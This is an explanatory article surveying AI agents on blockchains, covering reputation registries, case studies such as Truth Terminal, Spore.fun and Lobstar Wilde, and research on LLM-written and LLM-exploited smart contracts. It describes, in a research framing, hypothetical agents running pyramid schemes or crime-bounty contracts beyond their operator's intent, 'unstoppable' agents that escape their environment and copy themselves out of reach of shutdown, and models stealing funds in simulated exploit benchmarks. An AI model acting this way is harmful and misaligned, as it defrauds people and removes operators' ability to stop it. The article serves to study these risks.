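The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero.

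ERC-8004's designers anticipated some of this. They warn against averaging everybody's scores, and the registry's own averaging function requires the caller to list which reviewers to include. This keeps out the saboteur, but only if the caller already knows which reviewers to trust. The designers expect others to build systems for rating the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found none in place, though their study covers less than four months and one may still appear. Allen and colleagues doubt that such a system would preserve the original idea, because making a reputation system practical often means relying on some trusted authority. They also point out that a bad rating comes only after the damage has been done.

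### Harm that is hard to stop

Marino and Juels start from much the same properties of blockchains as Placeholder, but consider what happens when an agent makes a mistake, works for a criminal or pursues a goal nobody intended. They claim that access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates new kinds of harm, which do not arise when an agent uses ordinary money. They first published this argument in 2025 and revised it in 2026.

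They base this on four properties. *Sovereignty* means that no bank or government stands between the two sides of a transaction. Banks have to identify their customers, and they can block a payment or freeze an account. On a blockchain, this kind of control exists mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods, and an agent may learn to use exchanges with lax checks. *Immutability* means that nobody can reverse a payment or, in most cases, alter a contract. *Pseudonymity* means that the ledger shows addresses instead of names.

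SingularityNET's buyers and sellers rely on the fourth property, *trustless transactions*. A contract pays automatically once its conditions are met, so neither side needs to trust the other. Marino and Juels point out that this is especially useful to criminals, who tend not to trust each other and cannot go to court if a partner fails to pay.

In their main example, an operator gives an agent a harmless-sounding instruction to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a contract that runs a pyramid scheme, paying earlier investors with the deposits of later ones. This satisfies the instruction, although the operator did not ask for fraud. When new deposits stop coming in, most investors lose their money.

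Marino and Juels use this example to illustrate three "vectors", or routes, of harm. They call the first *autonomy*. Nobody can remove the contract from the chain, so it can go on taking victims' money even after the agent has stopped running. If the agent is still active, it can spend the proceeds on further schemes. The second is *anonymity*. The victims see an address, but neither they nor the police can tell from it whose agent it was or which server to switch off. Researchers also cannot easily count how many such schemes agents run.

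In the example for the third view, *automaticity*, the agent bets some of its profits on a future event, then deploys another contract that rewards whoever commits a crime that would make the bet pay off. The automatic payment makes the offer more credible. The person who accepts it may not know that a program made it, and the contract could still pay out after the agent is gone.

AI developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves, and Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency should count as one. Money helps with almost any goal, including renting more computers. On the ledger, an agent trading tokens to pay for a cyberattack would look like any other trader until the attack began. Some agents might also learn to use a blockchain even if their developers don't give them a wallet, so they want developers to test all agents for this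 ability.

Marino and Juels argue that only the combination of AI agents and blockchains produces new kinds of harm, rather than old ones carried out by agents. People have been running pyramid schemes as smart contracts for years, but agents, they say, work at scale, make mistakes, can have different goals from their makers, pursue intermediate goals such as getting money, and can develop dangerous capabilities.

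This argument is more convincing about how the schemes originate than about the harm each one does. A pyramid contract takes the same money from the same victims whether a person or an agent wrote it. But a human fraudster has to decide to commit fraud, can manage only so many schemes at once, and risks prison. In the example, nobody decides to commit fraud, and a thousand operators could give their agents the same instruction on the same day.

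Marino and Juels concede that the four properties have gaps. Exchanges often identify their customers, stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, investigators can follow payments on a public ledger, and some contracts include a way to stop them. They also accept that better training may make agents safe enough to reduce the danger. Their evidence so far is a handful of mishaps, and the pyramid scheme is hypothetical. They call for research into tests, monitoring and technical limits rather than a ban, and they warn that excessive controls would lose the support of blockchain users.

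The IC3 survey by Allen and colleagues describes a more extreme case, "unstoppable autonomous agents", which it defines as autonomous agents that cannot be shut down. Such an agent may also have a cryptocurrency wallet, social media accounts and other tools, but the definition does not require them. Somebody might build one on purpose, or an agent with an ordinary job might escape its restricted environment and copy itself elsewhere. The survey does not report that one exists, but it treats the abilities one would need as emerging. It leaves open how anyone could find and shut down such an agent on infrastructure where no single party can intervene.

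The survey also discusses contracts that reward crime. A contract alone has no good way to judge whether a crime has taken place, but a language model consulted through an oracle might be able to. The companies that run oracles could make their models refuse such requests, but they would need to know what the contract was for, and someone could set up a rival oracle that refused nothing.

### People remain in control

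The same survey's chapter on "misconceptions and half-truths" includes the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it lets the agent earn, spend and "survive" by itself. Allen and colleagues think this mixes up several meanings of "autonomous".

In AI research, an autonomous agent acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. The survey calls this intelligence autonomy. When people call a smart contract autonomous, they usually mean that nobody can easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which the survey calls execution autonomy. Today's agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily any execution autonomy. Giving an agent a wallet adds automation, since the agent can then pay without waiting for a person to approve each transaction. It doesn't add either kind of autonomy, because having money does not make a model more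 intelligent and an administrator can still switch off its server.

On this view, an agent with a wallet resembles an employee with a company card more than an independent business. The agent that buys weather data, for example, uses a model from one company, which can close the account, and a server owned by another. Its operator wrote its instructions, put the first money in its wallet and can stop refilling it. Circle can freeze its USDC. The wallet only removes the need for a person to approve each purchase, and the operator chose to remove that step.

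Automated payments don't need a blockchain either. Programs can already send instructions to banks, brokers and card networks, and Marino and Juels themselves list agent products from Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. The stockbroker Robinhood opened its service to agents in May 2026, at first only for trading shares. According to Crypto Valley Journal, 27 million funded accounts could use it. Placeholder wrote in 2023 that an economy of trading agents was "impossible" in traditional finance. That now looks too strong, at least for agents acting for a customer the bank or broker knows.

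Allen and colleagues do see an advantage in blockchain payments. The network treats an agent's transaction like anyone else's, and a hostile company or government can't easily block it. But people benefit from this as much as agents do. The survey calls for supporters of cryptocurrency to measure how these payments compare with centralised systems, on the grounds that they have mostly shown that agents can pay this way, not that it works better.

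The survey is equally cautious about the public record. An entry stating that a model gave a certain answer does not by itself prove that the model ran, let alone that the answer is right. Placeholder also hoped that blockchains would help separate machine-made from human-made content. Allen and colleagues point out that somebody could display an AI-generated image on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The blockchain would then hold a valid record of the photograph, even though the image it shows was AI-generated.

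In their chapter, Allen and colleagues say that none of the five claims they discuss is outright false, and they try to separate what is true in each from what still needs evidence. This is milder than Crypto Valley Journal's report that the researchers had refuted the industry's promises.

Their argument about wallets also has limits, because an administrator can switch off a server only if they know something is wrong, and victims can complain to an operator only if they can find one. Some developers already offer to run agents on networks of trusted execution environments with many different owners, where one administrator may not be able to stop the agent. Although a wallet does not create these conditions, an agent can use the money in it to pay for them.

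### How the warning and the scepticism fit together

The survey Juels co-edited says that a wallet does not protect an agent from being shut down. His paper with Marino is consistent with this. It warns that there may be no way to disable an agent with cryptocurrency, but only if the agent is also anonymous or runs on decentralised hardware, or both.

The two texts also use "autonomy" differently. In the survey's discussion of wallets, it concerns whether people can control the agent. Marino and Juels use it to mean how hard it is to stop an agent's harmful activity on the chain, including contracts that outlast the agent. An agent with no execution autonomy can still deploy a highly autonomous contract. In the pyramid scheme, an operator who shut down the agent would prevent it from deploying another contract, but the existing one would keep accepting deposits.

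Marino and Juels say that the new harms they describe do not arise with ordinary money, but according to the survey, agents can automate payments just as well without a blockchain. Both can be right, because a bank that lets a program make payments can still block or reverse them. Marino and Juels use "sovereignty" for much of what the survey lists as neutrality and resistance to censorship, and whether it is an advantage depends on what the agent is doing.

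When the University of Bern, whose researchers contributed to the survey, announced its publication, Juels called cryptocurrency a "hard" technology, whose programs enforce unambiguous results, and AI a "soft" one, which nobody fully understands. He said that combining them naively "can be like soldering Jell-O", but that combining them carefully could make AI more reliable. Juels is chief scientist of Chainlink Labs, which develops oracles, so he has a professional interest in such combinations.

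### Where the views part

One disagreement is about whether the code is sound. A chain that enforces a contract's rules exactly also enforces its mistakes, and depositors in Uranium Finance lost money to one. Placeholder assumes that the contracts agents use and build will mostly do what they should. Marino and Juels count bugs, along with fraud, among the causes of lasting harm. If agents write code as safe as that of good programmers, much of the worry about bugs goes away, but safe code can still be used for fraud, such as a pyramid scheme.

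Another question is whether anyone can stop the contract. Supporters of open access want services that no company or government can close, and Marino and Juels fear exactly such services. Many contracts can be stopped, though, because somebody holds an admin key. This weakens the case for both the benefit and the danger, and users have to trust whoever holds the key.

The sceptics' case depends most on whether people can stop the agent. They are right about an agent that runs on a rented server and has an attentive operator, but their case is weaker when the operator has lost interest, cannot be traced or has deliberately given up the means to stop it.

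Finally, the views differ on who is responsible for the harm. Placeholder would rely on reputation and collateral, but an agent can abandon a bad reputation by opening a new account, and it can lose collateral only if it has put some up. If people remain in control, the operator is the natural one to hold responsible, but the investors in Marino and Juels's pyramid scheme have only an address to identify the operator by.

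## What agents have launched, and how much was their own work

People often credit a token or contract to an AI agent that did only part of the work, and in the most famous case the agent launched nothing. To judge how much an agent did, it helps to know who wrote the code, who signed the transaction, who paid, who hosted the agent and who could have stopped it. The answers vary widely from case to case.

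Language models helped people launch tokens before agents did. In 2023 an artist named Mankind created the token Turbo with help from OpenAI's GPT-4 and became a multimillionaire on paper, according to Fortune (2023). Turbo is a memecoin, a token built around a joke or a story, whose price depends almost entirely on how much attention it gets. Most well-known tokens linked to agents are also memecoins.

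### Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, built Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own X account. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* reports that the bot was trained on material from two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and began to preach a mock religion based on an old internet shock image. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it a $50,000 grant in Bitcoin. The Defiant reports that it also pitched him a token that only people who had interacted enough with the bot could buy.

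On 10 October 2024 an unknown person launched Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a website for creating tokens on the Solana blockchain. The person launching a token there supplies a name, a symbol and a picture, and Pump.fun's program creates the token. Three days later Ayrey wrote on X that someone else had made GOAT and tagged Truth Terminal, "which then endorsed it". ForkLog, which quotes his post, also reports that the wallet that launched GOAT launched a token named after Truth Terminal's fictional pet.

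Supporters persuaded the chatbot to share a wallet address and sent it nearly two million GOAT, about 0.2% of the total, assuming Pump.fun's usual supply of one billion tokens. Those tokens were worth roughly $900,000 when GOAT's total market value was $450 million.

The bot only publicized the GOAT token. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* points out that the AI wrote the posts but Ayrey approved them before they went out. He could have withheld the endorsement, though he had no power over the token. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, say that the bot issued GOAT itself, but Ayrey's post contradicts this.

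### Spore.fun's self-funding agents

Hu and Rong studied Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents launched tokens. Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network, a company that rents out trusted execution environments (TEEs), opened it on 25 December 2024 to find out whether agents could support themselves financially and produce successors. Hu and Rong tracked the transactions, collected 17,214 posts that the first agent made on X between January and April 2025, and held two interviews with the developers.

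Each agent is an ElizaOS program running in one of Phala's TEEs, which also holds its private keys. The agent first launches a token on Pump.fun and promotes it on X, and the money it raises is supposed to pay the rent for its computer. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent runs a routine that creates a wallet for a "child", launches the child's token and copies the parent's settings with random changes, for example to how often it posts. An agent that doesn't reach the target within a set time, such as 14 days, shuts itself down, and its remaining money goes into a common fund.

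An agent's supply of a billion tokens is worth $500,000 on paper at only $0.0005 each. The agent could not sell all the tokens at that price, because each sale would lower the price.

The routine worked as programmed. The second generation had two agents, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running. Its token had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

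Much of the trouble came from "snipers", traders and bots that watched the wallets funding each new launch and bought the token in the same block it launched. Pump.fun sells new tokens on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with every purchase. Suppose the curve follows the constant-product rule and starts as though a pool held 30 SOL (Solana's currency) and one billion tokens. Ignoring fees, a sniper who pays 10 SOL gets 250 million tokens. The next buyer pays 10 SOL and gets 150 million. If the sniper then sells, they receive about 14.7 SOL, and the other buyer can then sell their tokens for only about 5.3 SOL.

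The developers devised and wrote patches against snipers, which the agents then ran. One patch spread the money over seven candidate launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least, but ordinary buyers complained. A later version abandoned any launch with suspicious early purchases and published the token's address only once the buying looked normal.

People shaped the successors too, even though one of the project's rules was that only AI should create AI. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes how holders of a parent's token vote on the purpose and character of its children. When a developer proposed adding this "community DNA", Adam posted that he wanted no human involvement in his line, while Eve welcomed it. The two had identical code, and Hu and Rong attributed the difference to chance and the conversations each had stored, rather than to intention. Tong then wrote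 separate rules for the two lines.

Spore.fun comes closest of these cases to a self-sovereign agent, one that pays for and continues its own operation without people. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the way there into four levels. At level 1 somebody else pays the agent's bills. An agent reaches level 2 when its expected income at least covers its costs:

expected income ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

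At level 3, an agent copies itself to new machines faster than anyone can shut the copies down, and at level 4 it also rewrites its own methods as conditions change. The original Spore.fun agent may have reached level 2, but it is hard to be sure because Hu and Rong report its wallet balance without comparing its income and costs. It had not reached level 3, because the whole family of agents ran on Phala's machines and the developers could end any of them with a kill switch. Qu and colleagues find only limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long.

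### AIxbt's lost ether

AIxbt is an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets on X and has its own wallet. At 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025, it sent an attacker 55.5 ETH, then worth about $106,200, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. The attacker had gained access to the agent's control panel and queued two prompts instructing it to make the transfer.

Marino and Juels list the AIXBT loss as a command injection attack, which could suggest that someone tricked the model with a message. The agent's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, said instead that the attacker gained access to the dashboard and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation", in a statement that appears in The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*. If so, a better model might not have prevented the loss, because the commands came through a trusted channel. The Block called the agent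 "supposedly" autonomous and did not rule out a scam.

The attack also suggests that the maintainer was normally in charge of the agent, because anyone with access to the dashboard, ordinarily the maintainer, could tell the agent to pay out its money.

### Token launches through OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs an AI agent on its user's computer and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Users extend it with add-ons called skills. It became very popular in January 2026, and many skills for launching tokens soon followed.

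*The AI Agent Economy Onchain* (Sawinyh, 2026) describes BitAgent, which the company Unibase released in early February. The user types something like "launch a token called LobsterCoin with 1 million supply". The agent deploys the token on BNB Smart Chain, provides the initial funds and starts trading, without asking the user to confirm anything. Once buyers complete the bonding curve, the funds move automatically to the exchange PancakeSwap.

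In this example, the user decides to launch a token and chooses its name and supply, and the add-on provides the procedure. The model turns the user's sentence into inputs for a tool and may handle the trading afterwards. This saves the user effort, but a web form with fields for the name and supply could do most of the same job. If an agent chose the name and when to launch, more of the launch would be its own work, but it still would not have written any of the code.

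Other services offer similar tools on Base and Solana. CryptoRank describes one of them, Clawnch, as a launchpad where only agents deploy tokens. People can still launch tokens there by telling their agents what to deploy.

### Contracts that an agent may have written

The best-known candidate for an agent that writes original contract code is clawd.atg.eth, or CLAWD, which Austin Griffith of the Ethereum Foundation started on 26 January 2026. A token linked to it soon reached a market value of $40 million, according to The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Deployers Rally as CLAWD Surges*. Here, too, other people launched the token. According to Sawinyh, they directed its trading fees to the agent's wallet, and the agent then deployed a vesting contract to lock up the proceeds and release them over time.

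This goes further than the BitAgent launches, because the agent apparently responded to its new income by deploying a contract with a purpose of its own. It is less clear whether the agent wrote the contract, since vesting contracts are standard and free templates exist. Coinranking's *What is clawd.atg.eth (CLAWD)?* says the agent writes, audits and deploys its contracts without human code review, but the page is a token listing, and these tend to repeat a project's own claims. It also describes the project as one human working with an agent and its helpers, so it does not establish how much Griffith contributed.

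From 3 to 8 February 2026, Circle, the issuer of USDC, held a programming competition in which agents submitted and judged the projects. It offered $30,000 in prizes, and one of its three categories was for the most novel smart contract. To be eligible, an agent had to submit a project in the right format and vote for at least five others. Circle counted 204 submissions and called the results mixed. Some of the most discussed projects could not win because their creators had not followed the rules.

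MEXC reports that the prize for the most novel contract went to MoltDAO, a fund that people pay into but only agents control, by proposing projects and voting on them. The entry came from an account on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The account doesn't show whether its owner thought of the idea, corrected the code or did nothing. Votes in MoltDAO are also hard to attribute, since a person could decide how an agent votes.

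### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift

Lobstar Wilde, an OpenClaw agent that gave away tokens worth about $450,000, did not create its token either. Its operator, Nik Pash, gave it an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in February 2026. Strangers then launched a memecoin in the agent's name, directed the trading fees to its wallet and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

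In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, traced the mistake to a crash. The agent had produced a tool name that exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, and the provider then rejected every further request in that conversation, so Pash had to start a new one. The agent reread its old messages and picked up the habit again, but it had never written down that it already owned 5% of the tokens.

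When a man asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and then checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed they all came from the new purchase, and sent them. If it had also checked its balance before buying, it could have subtracted to find how many tokens it had just bought.

Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives the usual figure for the loss, $441,788. That is the tokens' market value, and the recipient got only about $40,000 for the part he sold. Meanwhile, the publicity raised the token's price and brought in more trading fees. Pash said the wallet held over $300,000 that evening, six times what he had put in.

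That outcome made some people suspicious. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* mentions speculation on X that Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, had staged the episode. His explanation is detailed and plausible, but it depends on logs from his own computer.

### The contract between ClawBank's agents

On 18 June 2026 the companies ClawBank and Shodai announced that two AI agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a contract. ClawBank sets up legal entities, bank accounts and wallets for agents. In May it said that its agent Manfred had formed an American company and obtained a tax number. Shodai makes software that turns agreements into smart contracts. The agents' contract was a Ricardian contract, a form introduced by Ian Grigg in 1996 in which one agreement exists both as legal text and as data that a machine can process.

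ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, told the agents to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something", according to Unchained. The agents agreed on a deal for a logo, with a single milestone, and set the price, the deadline and the conditions for accepting the work. Both signed the agreement through an ordinary electronic signature service. The companies then linked it to a smart contract that tracks the milestone.

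According to this account, the agents chose what to trade and on what terms, which is more than the BitAgent user leaves to the model. They probably did not write the smart contract, because Shodai's documentation describes a system that deploys a contract from the definition of an agreement, much as Pump.fun makes a token from a name and a symbol.

The account comes from the two companies, both of which sell services for such deals. The agents on both sides seem to have been ClawBank's, so neither had much reason to bargain hard. Conder said the deal "was not a scripted demo". A full record of the agents' messages or a second deal with an unrelated buyer would help confirm that, but neither would show whether a court would enforce the agreement.

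People set up every one of these agents, and in each case somebody could probably have switched the agent off:

| Case | Who wrote the code | Who signed | Who paid | Who hosted the agent | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT, October 2024 | Pump.fun's programmers | an unknown person | probably the same person | Ayrey ran the bot | Ayrey could stop the bot, but not the token |
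| Spore.fun tokens, from December 2024 | Pump.fun's programmers; Tong's team wrote the launch routine | the agents, with keys in TEEs | the parent agents, with money from token buyers | Phala | the developers |
| AIxbt's transfer, March 2025 | no new contract | the agent's wallet, on an attacker's orders | the agent's wallet | unclear; the maintainer had the dashboard | the maintainer |
| CLAWD's vesting contract, early 2026 | perhaps the agent | the agent | the agent, with trading fees | probably Griffith | probably Griffith |
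| BitAgent launches, from February 2026 | probably Unibase | the user's agent | usually the user | the user | the user, until the launch |
| Lobstar Wilde's gift, February 2026 | no new contract | the agent | the agent, with tokens from strangers | Pash | Pash |
| ClawBank and Shodai, June 2026 | probably Shodai | the agents signed the document; unclear for the smart contract | unclear | probably ClawBank | probably ClawBank |

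Spore.fun's agents, CLAWD and Lobstar Wilde all got most of their income from people's trading in memecoins, and most of Truth Terminal's wealth came from a gift of memecoins. This income depends on publicity and can disappear when traders lose interest, so it is not good evidence that an agent can support itself financially by doing useful work.

### Why counts of agents are weak evidence

A handful of cases cannot show how common such agents are, and the published totals help little because they count registrations, which anyone can make for a transaction fee. Sawinyh cites more than 21,000 agents on the ERC-8004 registers in February 2026. RNWY's *ClawAgent* (2026), a page from a website for looking up registered agents, gives a figure of over 150,000 that spring.

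A registration can mean little. RNWY lists an "OllieLaoAgent", an "OllieLaoAgent2" and a proxy service that offers to make its customers' accounts harder to link. "Dr Clawdberg", which describes itself as a smart contract developer, registered on Base on 11 February. Three months later, QuickNode's *Agent #16812* (2026) marked it as inactive and showed feedback from one client.

Counting active addresses instead of registrations would not give the number of agents either, because the ledger doesn't show whether a person, a simple script or a language model controls an address. The count could also be too high or too low, since one agent can use many addresses and many agents can send their payments through a single x402 facilitator. When a launchpad's factory contract creates a token, the ledger records the factory as the creator, regardless of who requested the launch.

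There is also no agreement on what to count. The law firm Cahill notes in *A Ghost at the Table* (2026) that "AI agent" has no single accepted definition. Sawinyh thinks many registered agents are automations with fixed rules and fewer are driven by language models. A firm can report a higher number by including both.

Figures in dollars have similar weaknesses. Virtuals Protocol, the platform that AIxbt runs on, reports about $478 million of "agentic GDP", its own measure of what its agents produce, which includes the transactions they initiate. This measure can grow without anyone earning anything. If two agents trade the same $1,000 of tokens between themselves ten times, they generate $10,000 of transactions but are no richer. Virtuals, like most firms that publish such figures, also profits when it looks busy.

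Independent researchers have begun to check some of these claims. In *Where AI meets blockchain*, written for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, Wu (2026) says the data needed to assess AI's use of blockchains barely exists, and lists the amount of agent activity among the things that still need measuring. His example of how badly a register can mislead is io.net, a network that rents out computing power, which lists 327,000 devices although only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day.

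The most useful check on the agent totals is a study by Xiong and colleagues, which found that few agents on the ERC-8004 registers had a valid file listing a service. But a valid file does not prove that a model runs the agent, and the study was not designed to count agents that write contracts.

Hu and Rong learned more about a single project, Spore.fun, partly because they also talked to its developers. An observer who looked only at the transactions would have seen the project's agents get better at avoiding snipers and might have concluded that they had learned this by themselves.

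## Whether agents write contracts that are safe to leave running

A faulty contract can be harder to correct than a faulty web page, because the agent that deployed it may be unable to change the code, and strangers may already have put money into it by the time the agent notices the fault. Placeholder's case for open access assumes that agents will mostly get such code right. Tests so far suggest that they often don't, although most of the models tested are no longer the best available.

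### Why a fault costs more in a contract

Smart contracts often hold money, so a bug in one can let a thief take funds directly. A thief who finds a bug in ordinary software usually still has to find a way to turn it into money. In November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error in Balancer, an exchange that runs on contracts, to withdraw over $120 million of other people's funds, according to Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025), who studied such faults in a project for Anthropic and the research programme MATS.

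Attackers can also prepare in private, on a copy of the chain like the one an agent uses for testing. A short, simple contract is no safer from this than a complicated one. Xiao and colleagues compared several measures of complexity with the amounts stolen and found no meaningful link. The amounts depended mostly on how much money the contract held.

Losses from faulty contracts are usually final. *SmartEval* (Goel, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) cites two early disasters, the theft of $60 million from an investment fund called The DAO and the freezing of $300 million in Parity wallets. After the DAO theft in 2016, most of Ethereum's users adopted a change to the ledger that returned the money, but they have not done this for later victims. The Parity money became impossible to move because of a fault in 2017, and it is still frozen.

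A smart contract pays whenever its conditions are met, whereas a bank clerk might question a request to empty every account in the branch. Schneier (2025), in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, calls smart contracts "a dumb idea" because they lack a human process, which he regards as a security feature.

### What it means for a contract to be correct

Delvecchio, Fantazzini and colleagues (2026), in *SolBehave*, illustrate the problem with a small vault where people deposit and withdraw money. A model rewrites the withdrawal function and leaves out the check that the customer's balance covers the withdrawal. The code compiles and passes a test that deposits 10 units and withdraws 5, but it violates the specification that nobody can withdraw more than they own. As with Uranium's pools, only a test that tries to withdraw too much would expose the error.

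A contract can also meet its specification and still be a bad idea. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Hassan, 2026) includes a contract that refunds a list of people and undoes the whole transaction if any single payment fails. If one address on the list cannot accept ether, nobody gets a refund. This fault comes from the specification, so a programmer who followed it perfectly would produce the same fault.

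Financial contracts have a similar problem with prices. In the copied exchange with 10 ETH and 20,000 tokens, a single purchase with 10 ETH would leave about 20 ETH and 10,000 tokens in the pool, quadrupling the token's price in ether. A specification that tells a lending contract to value collateral at this pool's price is therefore unsound, even if the code implements it perfectly.

Allen and colleagues distinguish between trusting that a program ran as written and trusting that it reflects what a person wanted. Ethereum's nodes check only that it ran as written.

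### How well models write Solidity

Compilation rates depend heavily on the task. Goel and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, write 9,000 contracts from plain-language descriptions, using a chain of agents that wrote, audited and revised the code. About 86.5% of the contracts they checked compiled. In *SolAgent* (2026), the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced code that compiled for only 32 of 81 files from existing software projects. Code from GPT-5.1 compiled for 33 files, and code from GPT-5-mini for 26.

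The projects' original code passed all 1,188 of its tests. Sonnet 4.5's code passed 25.6% of them, GPT-5.1's 18.3% and GPT-5-mini's 14.1%. These scores are low partly because a file that doesn't compile can't pass any tests. The models answered a direct prompt. An agent that reads error messages and tries again should do better, but general-purpose agent programs in the same comparison gave mixed results. Sonnet 4.5 passed 28.4% with one of them and only 10% with another.

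Goel and colleagues also found that 35.3% of the 2,398 weaker contracts had missing logic, the most common problem, and 23.4% had errors in how the contract moved from one stage to the next, such as from "open" to "closed". Scores averaged 87.2 out of 100 for simple specifications and 71.8 for those with at least eight functions and five stages.

On the same scale, the generated contracts scored higher than contracts written by experts, 81.5 to 73.3. A contract gets more points for following the description closely, down to the names of its functions, and Goel and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's literal reading. Three doctoral researchers who scored 30 of the contracts agreed closely with the automatic scores, so the scoring seems consistent, but a high score doesn't show that a contract can safely hold money.

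Delvecchio and colleagues came closer to testing that. They took 250 real Ethereum contracts, deleted the code inside the functions and had seven models rewrite it from the function headings and short descriptions. Each model wrote ten versions of each contract and had one attempt to repair each version that did not compile. After repairs, the share that compiled ranged from 26.4% for the weakest model to 92.7% for the best, Gemma-4-31B.

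They then compared the new contracts with the originals in three ways:

- A fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of inputs automatically, called each function up to 10,000 times and looked for different results. It found none for 31.4% of the functions that compiled.
- They replayed up to 1,000 real transactions from each original's history, a method that *SolContractEval* (2025) had also used. For six of the seven models, between 13% and 31% of the contracts accepted a call that the original rejected, or the reverse.
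- They generated new sequences of calls that followed each contract's intended order of use. For the same six models, between 13% and 44% of the contracts differed.

Gemma-4-31B stayed below 3% in both replay tests. The fuzzer found many more differences than the replays because it also tried strange inputs that ordinary users never send and compared the values that functions returned. A fault in one function could also affect the result of another. The fuzzer's result is more relevant for a contract that holds money, since an attacker will send strange inputs too. But not every difference is dangerous, and a rewritten function could be stricter than the original.

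The third test often reached functions that no user had called in the recorded history, typically ones reserved for the owner. An agent that tests its copy by replaying the original's transactions would miss faults in those functions.

All seven models were small enough to run in compressed form on one high-end graphics card. The leading commercial models would probably do better, but the result still matters for self-sovereign agents, because an agent that doesn't depend on a model company may have to run a model of about this size. Small models can also improve. In *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models*, Tian (2026) worked with 5,470 contracts and found that further training on good Solidity code was the most effective way to make the results more reliable.

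### How many of the contracts are vulnerable

Do and colleagues generated 1,033 contracts with three commercial models and checked them with Slither, a program that scans Solidity for known patterns of faulty code. Slither flagged 47.4% of the contracts from GPT-4.1, 53.2% from Gemini 2.5 and over 75% from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These rates probably overstate the danger. A single low-severity warning was enough to count a contract as vulnerable, and most of the warnings were low-severity. The requests were also based on contracts chosen for their faults, and were worded in the style of a junior developer who doesn't mention security. But the rates leave out most economic faults, such as the unsound price in the lending example, because Slither can't recognise them.

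Sonnet 4.5 had the worst headline figure but the fewest high-severity warnings from Slither. It had 16, against 24 for GPT-4.1 and 41 for Gemini 2.5, across roughly similar numbers of contracts. Sonnet's contracts were also far longer, averaging 222 lines against 33 for GPT-4.1 and 59 for Gemini, so it had about 0.2 high-severity warnings per thousand lines, compared with about 2 for each of the others.

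### Faults that come with a copy

An agent can avoid many of these mistakes by copying code that has held large sums for years. But it also copies that code's faults, including some that are harmless in the original.

The second version of Compound, a lending service, has a rounding weakness that is dangerous only when a market is almost empty. Compound's own markets held large deposits, but a copy starts with none. Hundred Finance, which had copied the code, lost about $7 million through this weakness in April 2023. Sonne Finance, another copy, lost about $20 million in May 2024, when the weakness was already public.

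An agent could easily repeat this mistake. If it tests on a private copy of the chain, Compound's contracts already hold all their deposits, so everything works. The agent would have to test its own new market while it is still empty to see the problem.

A copied contract can also fail because it runs in a different environment from the original. In March 2022 Hundred Finance and Agave, a copy of the lender Aave, lost about $11 million between them on Gnosis Chain. Some tokens on that chain ran the recipient's code during a transfer, and the lending contracts had not been designed for such tokens. An agent that changes the copied code may also break a rule elsewhere in it, as Uranium's programmers did when they updated only two of the three numbers that needed changing.

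When many contracts copy the same code, a fault in that code is more profitable to find. In one simulated case from Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by also exploiting other pools and tokens with the same weakness. If thousands of agents start from the same few templates, finding one fault could affect all of their contracts.

### How well agents find faults

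Agents can look for faults in contracts to repair them or to steal. Xiao and colleagues used SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, to measure how well agents can steal. An agent gets a contract's source code and a private copy of the chain from before the attack, and has an hour to make a profit. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated thefts.

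Models may have read about many of these attacks during training, so the researchers also did a separate count of cases from after the models' training data ended. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of these 34 cases, taking up to $4.6 million in simulation. Xiao and colleagues estimate that simulated takings doubled every 1.3 months over the preceding year. But two of the faults account for 92% of the total value, so the trend depends heavily on when models first exploited those two.

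In a harder test, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known faults. Each model found two new faults, together worth $3,694. In one contract, a function meant only to calculate a user's rewards also changed the contract's records, because the developers had left out a keyword. The other contract belonged to a service for launching tokens with one click. It failed to check who should receive the trading fees when a token's creator had left that field blank.

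Two faults in 2,849 contracts is a low rate. The two models found no profitable attack on the other contracts in one attempt, but those contracts may still be unsafe.

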